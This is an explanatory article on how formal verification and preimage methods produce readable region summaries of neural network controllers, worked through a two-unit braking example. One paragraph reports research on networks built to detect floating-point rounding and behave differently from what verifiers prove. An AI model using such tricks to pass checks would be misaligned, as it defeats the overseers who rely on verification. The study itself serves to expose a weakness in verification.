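# Human-readable summaries of what a neural network controller does across regions of its input space

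## What a region summary says about a controller

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into actions, such as a thermostat or the software in a car that decides whether to brake based on the distance to the vehicle ahead. The measurements at a given moment make up the state, and the controller is a function that assigns an action to every state. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, this function is usually called a policy. An engineer who writes a controller by hand produces formulas or conditions that a colleague can read, whereas training a neural network to do the same job produces a table of numbers.

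A region summary is meant to recover readable statements from that table. Each statement covers a set of inputs, called a region, and describes whether the controller brakes for all, some or none of them. The simplest region is a box, which gives each input variable its own interval, for instance a distance between 0 and 0.2 and a speed between 0.5 and 1. A polytope is a more general region bounded by linear inequalities, each of which can involve several variables, so its faces are flat but can slant.

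Readers of such summaries want different levels of detail. Bayani and Mitsch (2020), who present *Fanoos*, a system that answers questions about learned controllers, name end users, certification authorities and engineers as readers. A passenger may want to know roughly what a self-driving car does when a person steps in front of it, while an engineer checking the actuators wants exact motor commands for exact conditions. Some properties also require a guarantee, such as that the car avoids collisions, while for others it is enough to describe a tendency, such as that the car drives slowly when the battery is low.

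### A braking controller with two inputs

Take a controller whose inputs are the distance d to an obstacle and the closing speed v, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes

N(d, v) = ReLU(v − d) − 0.5·ReLU(v + d − 1) − 0.1

and brakes when N is above 0. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function that returns its argument when the argument is positive and returns 0 otherwise, so ReLU(0.3) is 0.3 and ReLU(−0.3) is 0. Each of the two ReLU terms is one hidden unit of the network. Larger networks stack many such units in layers, but the principle is the same.

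A ReLU unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its argument unchanged. N is therefore linear on any part of the square where no unit switches, so we can find the braking region one part at a time.

If v is at most d, the first unit is off and N is at most −0.1, so the controller does not brake. Suppose then that v is greater than d. As long as v + d is at most 1, the second unit is off, and N = v − d − 0.1, which is above 0 exactly when v > d + 0.1. Once v + d exceeds 1, the second unit is on too, and

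N = (v − d) − 0.5(v + d − 1) − 0.1 = 0.5v − 1.5d + 0.4,

which is above 0 exactly when v > 3d − 0.8. The two border lines meet at d = 0.45, v = 0.55. That point lies on the line v + d = 1, so the second border takes over just where the first one ends. It reaches the top of the square, v = 1, at d = 0.6.

For d up to 0.45, the controller brakes exactly when v is above d + 0.1. For d from 0.45 to 0.6, it brakes exactly when v is above 3d − 0.8. For d above 0.6, it does not brake at any speed. The set of all inputs that lead to braking is called the action region of braking, or the preimage in mathematics. Here it is a polytope with corners at (0, 0.1), (0.45, 0.55), (0.6, 1) and (0, 1). The part with d up to 0.45 has area 0.30375 and the rest has area 0.03375, for a total of 0.3375, or about a third of the square.

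### What the weights and single decisions leave open

With two hidden units, the region can be derived from the weights in a few lines of algebra, but reading the weights one at a time is still misleading. The effect of a higher closing speed, for example, depends on which units are on. Where both are on, N rises by 0.5 for each unit of v, which pushes the controller towards braking. But where v is below d and v + d is above 1, only the second unit is on, and N falls as v grows. At a distance of 0.9, raising the closing speed from 0.5 to 0.8 moves N from −0.3 to −0.45, further away from braking.

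Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, attributes the difficulty to several causes that compound one another. A typical network has hundreds or thousands of parameters. The effect of one input can depend on the values of the others and can change direction, as it does above. The hidden units of a trained network often do not correspond to anything a specialist would recognise, because a meaningful feature may exist only as a pattern across many units, each of which contributes to several features. Other kinds of model can also be hard to understand. Bayani and Mitsch analysed a polynomial model of computer processor usage and found it far from clear how the model behaved over its original inputs, even though its coefficients can at least be interpreted individually. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous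 Policy Explanation*, similarly point out that inspecting a robot's control code does not guarantee that a human co-worker will learn anything useful about its behaviour.

One could instead explain each decision as it occurs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) separates local explanations, which account for the output on one input, from global ones, which cover the whole model. Suppose the braking controller brakes at d = 0.3, v = 0.45. A correct local explanation is that the closing speed exceeded the distance by 0.15, above the limit of 0.1. An operator might well apply that explanation to d = 0.5, v = 0.65, where the difference is also 0.15. But there the second unit is on, N is −0.025, and the controller does not brake. The explanation was correct for the first state but did not specify which other states it covered.

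A certifier needs to know that extent. Saulières (2026), in a survey also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a particular sequence of actions, or the policy. Region summaries belong in the last group.

### Four statements about a region

B is the braking region, and R is whatever region a sentence mentions. We need to distinguish four kinds of statement, which differ in their quantifiers, that is, in which inputs they cover.

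| Statement | Exact content | What refutes it | Example for the braking controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in R | Every input in R is in B | One input in R without braking | It always brakes when d is at most 0.2 and v is at least 0.5. |
| Never in R | No input in R is in B | One input in R with braking | It never brakes when d is at least 0.6. |
| Only in R | Every input in B is in R | One input outside R with braking | It brakes only when d is below 0.6 and v is above 0.1. |
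| Usually in R | At least a stated share of R is in B | A measurement of the share; no single input is enough | It usually brakes (97% of the area) when d is at most 0.5 and v is at least 0.5. |

A region is an always-region if the first statement holds for it, and a never-region if the second does. The box in the last row is a mixed region because it contains some inputs where the controller brakes and others where it does not, such as d = 0.5, v = 0.6. A mixed region differs from an undecided region, for which a method of analysis has proved neither "always" nor "never". Whether a region is mixed depends on the controller and not on the method, but a better method may prove that an undecided region is an always-region.

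"Only in R" means "never outside R", so it stays true when R grows, while "always in R" stays true when R shrinks. A tiny R can therefore make an always-claim true but uninformative, and taking R to be the whole square does the same for an only-claim. Either claim is more informative the closer R is to B. A region that lies inside B is an inner approximation, and its coverage is the share of B's volume that it contains. The always-box in the table has area 0.1, so its coverage is about 30%. A region that contains all of B is an outer approximation. The one in the third row has area 0.54, and the controller brakes on 62.5% of that area.

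The word "when" in a summary is ambiguous, because it can mean "only when", "whenever" or "usually when". The sentence "it brakes when the distance is below 0.6 and the closing speed is above 0.1" is true if "when" means "only when". If it means "whenever", the sentence is dangerously false, because an operator would expect braking at d = 0.5, v = 0.3, where there is none. If it means "usually when", the sentence is true provided that braking in 62.5% of the region counts as "usually". The sentence "it brakes when the distance is at most 0.2 and the closing speed is at least 0.5" is true if "when" means "whenever", but a reader who takes it to mean "only when" will wrongly believe that the controller never brakes outside those limits, where about 70% of the braking region lies.

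In the research literature, authors use similar wording to make different claims. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, uses rules of the form "if the input lies in this box, then the class is C". He accepts a rule only after proving that no input in the box falls into the opposite class, so the rule always holds within the box. When a user asks Fanoos "when do you" do something, the answer may include extra situations but never intentionally omits a relevant one, so it means that the behavior occurs only in the situations listed. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, let a branch of a decision tree end when, with high probability, nearly all the inputs that reach it (at least 95% with their settings) belong to one class, so their rules are "usually" statements.

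For a deterministic controller, which always gives the same action in the same state, "usually" describes variation among the states in R, not chance inside the controller. The share of states in which the controller takes an action depends on how one weights them. The 97% in the table weights every point of the box equally. If most real traffic fell in the corner where d is between 0.45 and 0.5 and v is between 0.5 and 0.6, the relevant figure would be the one for that corner, where the controller brakes on only about 8% of the area. "Usually" therefore means very little unless the summary states the distribution of inputs.

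"Always" can also be stricter than anyone needs. The controller brakes at every point of the box with d at most 0.2 and v at least 0.3 except the corner d = 0.2, v = 0.3, where N equals 0. That one point makes the always-claim false, although it has no area and no sensor would reliably land on it. Bayani and Mitsch give this strictness as a reason for offering statistical answers alongside formal ones.

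### Where the regions come from

Craven describes a method that Saito and Nakano published in 1988 as one of the first for reading regions off a trained network. It searched for rules over yes-or-no inputs, such as "if x1 and not x2, then y". Each input can appear positively, appear negatively or be absent, so n inputs give 3ⁿ candidate rules, and ten inputs give 59,049. Saito and Nakano therefore limited the length of the rules. They tested each candidate by running the network on two chosen combinations of input values. This test accepted some rules that were too general, because the network could behave differently on combinations they had not tried.

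In 1993, Gallant replaced the two trial inputs with intervals. An input that the rule did not mention could take any permitted value, and his procedure carried the resulting range of values through the network to the output. The procedure was sound in the verification sense. It accepted only valid rules, so its "always" and "never" claims have no exceptions under the stated assumptions. It also rejected some valid rules, because it treated the hidden units as if they varied independently of one another.

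Thrun's validity interval analysis, published in 1995, tightened these ranges. To test the rule "every input in this box has class C", it assumes that some input in the box gives the opposite class. It then narrows the interval of every unit, forwards and backwards through the layers, using linear programming (which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints). If any interval becomes empty, no such input exists and the rule holds. A search for rules can start with the broadest conjectures, "everything is in C" and "nothing is in C", and split those it cannot prove into smaller boxes. It can also start from a single input and enlarge the box around it for as long as the proof succeeds.

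Thrun tried the second kind of search on a network that modelled a robot arm with five joints, to find which joint positions kept the tip of the arm clear of the table. One rule, which set upper limits on only two of the joint angles, covered 17.1% of all configurations, but later rules added less. The first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the space on average, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and 10,000 covered 84.4%. The boxes had to become ever smaller near the boundary between safe and unsafe configurations, and no finite number of them would have filled the space. The braking controller has the same problem on a smaller scale, because upright boxes cannot fill the space along a slanted edge. Thrun wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that compact and accurate rule sets exist for arbitrary networks.

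Craven and Shavlik gave up the proof to get a shorter summary. Their program queries the network and grows a decision tree that imitates its outputs. The tree is called a surrogate, and its fidelity is the share of a stated set of inputs on which it and the network agree. Craven later applied the method to a real control problem, using a network that controlled whether an elevator car stopped at a floor or continued. A fully connected network of that size has 1,002 weights and biases. The tree had four internal nodes, and its action matched the network's in roughly 90% of the states that came up in simulation.

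*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) reviewed existing methods for extracting rules from neural networks. In 2017, Hayes and Shah presented work on robots that describe their own policies to co-workers. From 2020, Fanoos combined formal verification techniques with answers in the user's vocabulary.

Current summaries still get their regions from proof, sampling or imitation, and each supports different claims. Proof covers every input in a region, so it can establish "always", "never" and "only", but it requires more computation and often more boxes. Sampling runs the controller on selected inputs. It can refute an "always" with one counterexample and can estimate a "usually", but a finite sample does not by itself establish "always" over a continuous region. Imitation yields the shortest descriptions, but as Milani and colleagues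 point out, the reader sees the approximating model rather than the original policy. The descriptions are exact for that model and hold for the controller only as far as the model matches it.

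## Proving that an action is always or never taken in a box

A box contains infinitely many inputs, so nobody can test them all to prove that the controller always takes an action there. A verifier, a program that proves or refutes claims about a network, instead computes limits on the output that hold everywhere in the box. The braking controller always brakes in the box if the lower limit on N is above 0, and never brakes there if the upper limit is 0 or less. Rough limits can be enough, since a lower limit of 0.2 proves that the controller always brakes even if the true minimum is 0.3. A verifier can therefore start with rough limits and compute better ones only where the rough ones prove neither claim.

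### Passing intervals through the network

The limits that take the least computation come from interval propagation, which replaces each number in the network's calculation with an interval containing every value it can take. *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) uses this arithmetic to assess spacecraft controllers. The sum of [a₁, b₁] and [a₂, b₂] is [a₁ + a₂, b₁ + b₂]. Their difference is [a₁ − b₂, b₁ − a₂], because a difference is smallest when the first number is smallest and the second is largest. Multiplying an interval by a constant multiplies both ends, and a negative constant also swaps them. ReLU never falls when its argument rises, so applying it to both ends gives the interval of its outputs.

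The calculation goes through the network one layer at a time. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. To get the lower bound of that sum, the verifier uses the lower bound of every input with a positive weight and the upper bound of every input with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the upper bound. It then applies ReLU to both bounds and passes the resulting intervals to the next layer. Doing this for a whole box takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

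In the box with d from 0 to 0.2 and v from 0.6 to 1, v − d lies in [0.4, 1], which ReLU leaves unchanged. The other argument, v + d − 1, lies in [−0.4, 0.2]. ReLU turns this into [0, 0.2], and multiplying by −0.5 gives [−0.1, 0]. Adding the two intervals and subtracting 0.1 puts N in [0.2, 0.9], so the controller always brakes in this box.

In the box with d from 0.5 to 1 and v from 0 to 0.5, v − d lies in [−1, 0], so the first ReLU term is 0. The other term contributes between −0.25 and 0, so N lies in [−0.35, −0.1] and the controller never brakes in this box.

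The box with d from 0 to 0.5 and v from 0.5 to 1 gives [−0.35, 0.9], which has values on both sides of 0, so this box is undecided.

### Splitting undecided boxes

If the calculation is inconclusive for a box, the box can be cut into smaller ones and the calculation repeated. Bacci (2021), in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses this procedure to divide a box of states into parts where an action is either always or never taken. The program keeps a queue of boxes and computes an upper and a lower limit for each one. If the limits show which case holds, it files the box under "always" or "never". Otherwise it cuts the box in half along its longest side and returns both halves to the queue. The two resulting lists are a crude summary of the controller's behavior by region.

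Halving both sides of the undecided box gives these four quarters:

| d | v | Limits on N from intervals | True range of N | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 | [0.15, 0.65] | [0.15, 0.65] | Always |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.75 to 1 | [0.275, 0.9] | [0.4, 0.9] | Always |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | [−0.225, 0.4] | [−0.1, 0.4] | Undecided, and in fact mixed |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 to 1 | [−0.1, 0.65] | [0.025, 0.525] | Undecided, but in fact always |

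The last row shows the weakness of interval propagation. The controller brakes at every point of that quarter, yet the computed lower limit is −0.1. To reach −0.1, the calculation combines the smallest value of v − d (0.25, at v = 0.75) with the largest value of v + d − 1 (0.5, at v = 1), but no input has both speeds. Evans and Armellin call this the dependency problem and give a minimal example: subtracting an interval from itself should give 0, but interval subtraction turns [0, 1] − [0, 1] into [−1, 1]. Only v causes the problem here, because a larger d lowers N through both terms, so both are at their worst at the same distance.

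Cutting the box helps because the computed lower limit allows v to take different values in the two terms, and a narrower interval reduces how far those values can differ. In this quarter, the limit falls short of the true minimum by exactly half the width of the v interval. Halving that interval, then twice halving whichever piece remains undecided, gives four strips that all have positive lower limits. The choice of side matters, because halving d instead would leave the limit at −0.1 in the half that contains d = 0.5. Bacci's rule is to cut the longest side, which requires no knowledge of the network. Evans and Armellin instead cut along the variable they estimate contributes most to their approximation's error.

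Along a slanted border some boxes stay mixed however small they become, so Bacci's procedure stops at a chosen precision and leaves them undecided.

### Keeping the inputs in the formula

A verifier can avoid much of this splitting if it carries a linear expression in d and v through the network instead of two numbers. In the quarter that interval propagation failed to settle, v − d is at least 0.25 and v + d − 1 is at least 0, so neither unit switches and

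N = 0.5v − 1.5d + 0.4

holds exactly. The two appearances of v have merged into one. The expression is smallest at d = 0.5, v = 0.75, where it equals 0.025, and this proves the always-claim without a single cut.

A unit that can switch inside the box has no single linear expression. Suppose its argument x ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. The output y = ReLU(x) then satisfies

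y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The last inequality comes from the straight line that joins the two ends of the bent ReLU graph. The three inequalities enclose the graph in a triangle, which the verifier uses in place of the graph. Bacci takes these inequalities from an earlier verifier called Planet.

In the original undecided box, with d from 0 to 0.5 and v from 0.5 to 1, the argument v + d − 1 runs from −0.5 to 0.5. The upper line is therefore y ≤ 0.5(v + d − 1) + 0.25. Since v is never below d in this box, the other unit contributes v − d exactly, and

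N ≥ (v − d) − 0.5·[0.5(v + d − 1) + 0.25] − 0.1 = 0.75v − 1.25d + 0.025.

The smallest value of the right-hand side is −0.225, which is closer to the true minimum of −0.1 than the −0.35 from plain intervals, though no correct lower limit can be above 0 in a mixed box. In deeper networks the triangles' errors accumulate from layer to layer, but they are usually still much smaller than those of plain intervals. The triangles take more computation per box.

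### Solvers that always reach an answer

Given enough time, a complete verifier proves every true claim and refutes every false one, at least in exact arithmetic. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) describes a query to the verifier as a network, a condition on the input and a condition on the output. The verifier either returns an input for which both conditions hold (SAT, for satisfiable) or proves that none exists (UNSAT). To prove a claim, one queries for a counterexample, and an UNSAT result means the claim is true.

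A verifier can classify a box with two queries. In the first, it searches the box for an input where the controller does not brake, and UNSAT proves that the controller always brakes there. In the second, it searches for an input where the controller does brake, and UNSAT proves that it never does. If both queries return SAT, the box is mixed, and the verifier has found an example of each. For the box with d from 0 to 0.5 and v from 0.5 to 1, it could return d = 0.5, v = 0.5, where N is −0.1, and d = 0, v = 1, where N is 0.9. A box remains undecided only if the verifier runs out of time.

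Complete verifiers use the fact that a ReLU network is linear once we fix which units are on. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) searches for values that satisfy a formula combining logical choices with arithmetic. It treats each unit as a choice between two cases, where either the input x ≥ 0 and the output y = x, or x ≤ 0 and y = 0. The solver picks a case for some units and checks whether the remaining linear constraints have a solution. If they don't, it goes back and tries the other case. Amir and colleagues' tool, whiRL 2.0, sends its queries to Marabou, an SMT-based verifier.

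Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a switch z that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·z and y ≤ x − l·(1 − z).

These inequalities force y = x when z = 1 and y = 0 when z = 0. The solver first lets z take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear. The largest possible y then lies on the upper line of the triangle described earlier. The solver computes a limit from this relaxed problem. If the limit is not tight enough, the solver makes two copies of the problem, one with z = 0 and one with z = 1, and continues with each.

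This alternation between computing limits and dividing the problem is called branch and bound. A verifier can divide the input box, as Bacci does, or divide on the state of a unit. In the mixed box above, dividing on the unit for v + d − 1 cuts the box along the slanted line v + d = 1, and N is exactly linear on each side.

### Controllers with several actions

A controller with more than two actions usually has one output for each, called its score, and takes the action with the highest score. If s_a(x) is the score of action a at input x, the controller always takes a in a box when

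s_a(x) − s_b(x) > 0 for every x in the box and every other action b.

To prove that action a is always taken when there are five actions, a verifier has to find a positive lower bound on the score difference s_a(x) − s_b(x) for each of the four other actions b. To prove that a is never taken, it only has to show that a loses to some other action at each input, and that action can vary across the box. For example, a steering controller that turns left in one half of a box and right in the other never goes straight, even if neither "left" nor "right" beats "straight" throughout the box. Ignoring ties, a is never taken exactly when the smallest of the differences s_a(x) − s_b(x) is below 0 at every x in the box. Finding one action that beats a throughout the box is sufficient but not necessary to prove this. When no single action does, splitting the box often produces smaller boxes in which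 one does.

Computing limits on the difference between two scores can show which is higher when limits on each score separately cannot. Suppose the score for braking is v + 0.2 and the score for coasting is v − 0.1, with v between 0 and 1. The separate intervals, [0.2, 1.2] and [−0.1, 0.9], overlap, so they don't show which score is higher, but the difference is 0.3 everywhere. Bacci adds an "action layer" to the end of the network for this purpose. Its single output is negative where the network takes the action being checked and positive where it does not, so the splitting procedure only has to determine the sign of one number.

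### Finding where a region ends

In the examples so far, the box was given. A useful summary also has to find limits, such as the greatest distance up to which the controller always brakes. Let v range from 0.5 to 1 and d from 0 to t. The verifier proves that the controller always brakes for t = 0 and refutes this for t = 1. It refutes the claim at the midpoint, 0.5, proves it at 0.25 and 0.375, and refutes it at 0.4375. Each query halves the interval containing the limit, so seven midpoints locate it to within 0.01. Increasing t from 0 in steps of 0.01 would take 41 queries to reach the first failure, at t = 0.4.

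This binary search relies on the answer changing only once. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) prove in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* that if every input in a set leads to an output in some range, the same is true for every subset of those inputs and every range containing the original one. As t grows, each box contains the one before it, so an input that violates the claim in one box also violates it in every later box.

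Yang and colleagues built a tool called Reinfier around such searches. The user writes a property with variables in place of some of its numbers, and Reinfier looks for breakpoints, the values at which the verifier's answer switches between "proven" and "falsified". With one variable, it checks both ends of the permitted range and, if the verifier's answers differ, runs a binary search between them. When the verifier falsifies a claim, it returns an exception, and Reinfier continues from the exception's value. In the braking example, if the query for t = 0.5 returns d = 0.45, v = 0.5, the search can lower its upper limit to 0.45 at once. With several variables, Reinfier steps through all but the last at fixed intervals and runs a binary search on the last for each combination.

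Amir and colleagues had already used a similar search in 2021 on Aurora, a controller that sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet. Aurora's 30 inputs are three statistics for each of its last ten rate changes. Its neural network has one hidden layer of 48 ReLU units and a single output, which is positive to raise the rate and negative to lower it. One of the statistics is the sending ratio, the rate at which data leaves the sender divided by the rate at which it arrives. A high ratio means data is being lost on the way, so Aurora ought to slow down.

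The user chooses an upper limit P for the sending ratio and keeps the latency statistics close to their best values. The search then looks for a lower limit L such that Aurora always reduces its rate when all ten sending ratios lie between L and P. This always-region has 30 dimensions but can be described in one sentence, and whiRL 2.0 found it within a few seconds. The search stops when the last proved and last refuted values of L are no more than 1 apart, so the true region may extend a little further. The published pseudocode also treats L = P as proved without checking it, so if every later query finds an exception, the procedure returns an unverified limit. Reinfier avoids this by testing both ends first.

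The same method can search over the output while the input box stays fixed. Amir and colleagues used it to find how far Aurora could cut its rate under excellent network conditions, where it should not cut the rate at all. For a controller with a continuous output, such as brake pressure, this search yields statements like "in this box it always applies at least this much pressure". whiRL 2.0 also lets the user remove the constraints on an input field. If the query is still UNSAT, the claim holds for any value of that field, and the summary can leave the field out.

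### When the answer changes more than once

Binary search is no longer safe when a region of fixed size slides through the input space, because later regions do not contain the earlier ones. Suppose the braking controller brakes gently when N is above 0 and at most 0.3, and hard when N is above 0.3. At d = 0.2, N equals v − 0.3 for speeds between 0.2 and 0.8, so the controller brakes gently when v is above 0.3 and at most 0.6. Now slide a window of width 0.1 along v and check at each position whether the controller always brakes gently. The answer is no for the window from 0 to 0.1, yes from 0.4 to 0.5, and no from 0.9 to 1. A search that compares only the first and last windows gets the same answer for both and misses the change in between.

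Stepping through the positions at fixed intervals finds both changes if the steps are small enough not to skip the band. Yang and colleagues base what they call an intuitiveness examination on this kind of linear search. Engineers often expect a controller to respond in one direction. For example, they may expect Aurora to become more likely to reduce its rate as network conditions worsen. Reinfier steps through the variable and counts the breakpoints, and the controller passes if there is at most one.

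The test is informative only if both ends of the input interval move. In all four of Yang and colleagues' examples, the variable either moves one end while the other stays fixed, or relaxes the limit on the output. Their theorem rules out a second breakpoint in such cases for any neural network, so passing the test is no evidence that the controller behaves intuitively. Testing whether it does would require checking a series of narrow, separate intervals of network conditions.

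### Many boxes that cannot grow

Searching for one limit at a time also yields whole boxes, but the result can depend on which limit is extended first. For example, a search can start from the input d = 0.25, v = 0.5, where the controller brakes, and extend each side as far as the proof allows. If the search first raises the upper limit on d, that limit can reach just below 0.4. The lower limit on v must then stay at 0.5, so the box covers d below 0.4 and v from 0.5 to 1. If the search first reduces the lower limit on v, that limit can reach just above 0.35. The upper limit on d must then stay at 0.25, so the box covers d up to 0.25 and v above 0.35.

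Both boxes are maximal: neither can grow on any side without including an input for which the controller does not brake. Their areas are 0.2 and 0.1625. There are infinitely many maximal boxes, because every point on the slanted border of the braking region is the corner of one. The largest has its corner where the two border lines meet, with d below 0.45 and v at least 0.55. Its area is 0.2025, which is 60% of the braking region.

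The limits in an always-statement therefore depend partly on the search. In the statement that the controller always brakes when d is below 0.4 and v is at least 0.5, the values 0.4 and 0.5 are not thresholds inside the controller. The controller also brakes at d = 0.3, v = 0.45, a point outside both of the boxes grown from d = 0.25, v = 0.5. The limits in Thrun's rules for the robot arm also depend partly on the search, because those rules came from enlarging boxes around single inputs.

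### How the cost grows

The number of inputs matters most for methods that split the input space. If the braking controller's whole input square is divided into 16 equal squares, interval propagation settles nine and leaves seven undecided. With 64 squares, it leaves 15 undecided. Halving the sides therefore cuts the undecided area from 44% to 23% of the whole square but roughly doubles the number of undecided boxes. These boxes are concentrated along the border between actions, which has one dimension fewer than the input space. With n inputs, halving every side therefore multiplies their number by roughly 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 2 for the braking controller, 32 for a controller with six inputs, and more than 500 million for one with Aurora's 30.

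Evans and Armellin (2026) tested splitting on problems where few quantities vary. They followed a spacecraft through its whole manoeuvre to check whether it would come close enough to its target. In an orbital rendezvous, where two position coordinates of the starting state varied, their program split the starting region into 35 parts and assessed 92.2% of the region as safe. The controller had five hidden layers of 32 units. For a transfer from Earth to Mars, with three varying coordinates and layers of 64 units, the program needed 478 parts, although part of the increase may come from a much stricter error tolerance. These assessments fall slightly short of proof in the sense used here, because the method approximates the spacecraft's motion with polynomials and estimates the remaining error by extrapolating from the sizes of their terms.

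For methods that split on whether each unit is on or off, the number of units that can switch matters more. Aurora's 48 units allow 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 280 trillion. A solver examines only a tiny fraction of them, because the limits on a small box fix most units and rule out whole groups of combinations. The worst-case time still grows exponentially, and checking claims about several steps in a row makes it worse because each step adds another copy of the network to the query. In 2021, Amir and colleagues checked one property of Aurora that needed two copies in a few seconds, but a different property that needed five copies took about 4.5 hours.

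The longer run also shows that a proof covers only the query as written. Yang and colleagues later checked the corresponding property with Reinfier and found it false. They found that the earlier work had encoded the property incorrectly, and they report that its authors confirmed the mistake.

Verifiers have improved since then, and an annual competition compares them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost, and the teams choose their settings before they see the final test sets. The competition uses standard file formats for networks (ONNX) and for the properties to prove (VNN-LIB), which make it easier to run several verifiers on the same box and compare their answers.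 The results don't give a single limit on network size, because the difficulty depends on the network, the box and the property together. For example, a narrow box that just touches a border in a small network may be harder to verify than a wide box far from any border in a large one.

### Proofs about real numbers and the deployed program

All the calculations above treat N as a function of real numbers. A computer stores numbers to limited precision and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. At d = 0.3 and v = 0.4, a program in ordinary double precision can compute N as (0.4 − 0.3) − 0.1 or as 0.4 − (0.3 + 0.1), which are equal in exact arithmetic. The first gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is above 0, so the controller brakes, while the second gives exactly 0, so the controller does not brake.

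Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this gap affects all the state-of-the-art verifiers they know of. A verifier may correctly bound the network's output in exact arithmetic without bounding the output of the deployed program, whose rounding can depend on the hardware and software. They built networks that detect features of their environment, such as the precision and order of the operations, and behave differently depending on what they detect. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. The experiment shows that a proof over real numbers gives no guarantee about the program that runs, but because they designed these networks to deceive, it does not show how often rounding invalidates a claim about an ordinary controller.

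For a small network, an engineer can reduce the risk by requiring the lower limit on N to exceed a margin, say 0.001, before accepting an always-claim. Ordinary rounding errors in the braking controller are far smaller than that. In a deep network, later layers can amplify rounding differences from earlier ones, so the engineer has to derive the margin from an analysis of that network's errors. Szász and colleagues argue that limits on the deployed output are significantly harder to compute than limits on the exact output. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem for proofs that small changes to an input leave the network's decision unchanged.

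## Describing the whole region where an action is taken

A verifier can prove a property of a box of inputs only after someone proposes the box. An engineer who wants to know when the controller brakes has no box to propose, and would rather specify the action and get back every input that leads to it. For a ReLU network, this set of inputs has a simple structure, but a full description can require an enormous number of pieces, so most methods compute a slightly smaller region inside the set, a slightly larger region that contains it, or both.

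### One piece for each pattern of units

A ReLU network is linear once we fix which units are on. Each unit's argument is then a linear expression in the inputs, so "this unit is on" is a linear inequality, and the inputs that produce a given on/off pattern form a polytope. A condition such as "N is above 0" or "braking scores higher than every other action" adds more linear inequalities. The inputs in one pattern that lead to the action therefore also form a polytope, and the whole action region is a union of these polytopes.

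The braking controller has two units, each either on or off, which gives four patterns. It never brakes when the first unit is off, which rules out two patterns. When only the first unit is on, the braking inputs form a triangle with corners (0, 0.1), (0.45, 0.55) and (0, 1). When both units are on, the braking inputs form a triangle with corners (0, 1), (0.45, 0.55) and (0.6, 1). The triangles share an edge along v + d = 1 and together make up the four-cornered braking region.

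Twenty units allow about a million patterns, but many may never occur. If the network has two inputs and all 20 units are in one layer, each unit draws one line across the input square. A new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the 20 lines cut the square into at most 211 parts. More inputs and layers allow far more parts, and in the worst case the number grows exponentially with the number of units.

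In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) timed an exact method that Matoba and Fleuret published in 2020. They first ran it on a network that chooses one of four parking lots, with two inputs and one layer of 20 units. The method took about 53 minutes per lot, though each answer consisted of only 7 to 20 polytopes. On nine aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 21 hidden units each, it took 106 minutes on average and returned 131 polytopes. It could not handle networks with two layers of 64 units.

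### How hard an exact answer is

Marzari and colleagues named the problem of finding the exact action region *AllDNN-Verification* in 2023, according to *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025). This problem is at least as hard as ordinary verification, which Katz and colleagues proved NP-complete for ReLU networks in 2017. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

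A verifier that looks for a single braking input is checking whether the braking region is empty. A complete list or count of the region's polytopes answers that question, because the region is empty exactly when it has no polytopes. The region's exact volume answers it too. N is continuous, so if it is above 0 at one input, it is also above 0 in a small neighbourhood, which has nonzero volume. Counting and measuring therefore cannot be easier than verification, and they may be harder. Zhang and colleagues point out that computing the exact volume of even a single polytope takes a lot of computation and requires specialised tools.

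Everything above is about describing the region exactly. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* also defines a less demanding version of the problem, in which the goal is to find disjoint polytopes inside the action region that together cover at least a chosen share of its volume.

### Cutting a box along a linear bound

*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) computes such inner approximations from the linear bounds that verifiers already use. PREMAP extends this method to outer approximations.

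A verifier finds a linear lower bound L(d, v) on N over the box, then uses only the smallest value of L. The preimage method keeps the whole expression. Wherever L is above 0, N is too, so the inputs in the box with L > 0 form a polytope in which the controller always brakes. If U is a linear upper bound on N, then U is above 0 wherever N is, so the polytope where U > 0 contains every braking input in the box.

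In the box with d from 0 to 0.5 and v from 0.5 to 1, the lower bound was 0.75v − 1.25d + 0.025. Its smallest value is −0.225, so it could not prove that the controller always brakes in the box. But the bound is positive wherever d is below 0.6v + 0.02, which proves that the controller always brakes in that part. That part makes up 89% of the box and 92% of the braking area in it.

If the controller has several actions, the method computes one bound for each comparison between scores, and the polytope must satisfy all of them. If an action is compared with three others, each polytope therefore has up to three slanted faces, plus the sides of the box.

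The bounds leave some freedom. If a unit can switch inside the box, its output is at least αx for any α between 0 and 1, where x is its argument. Over the whole input square, the braking controller satisfies

N ≥ α(v − d) − 0.25(v + d) − 0.1.

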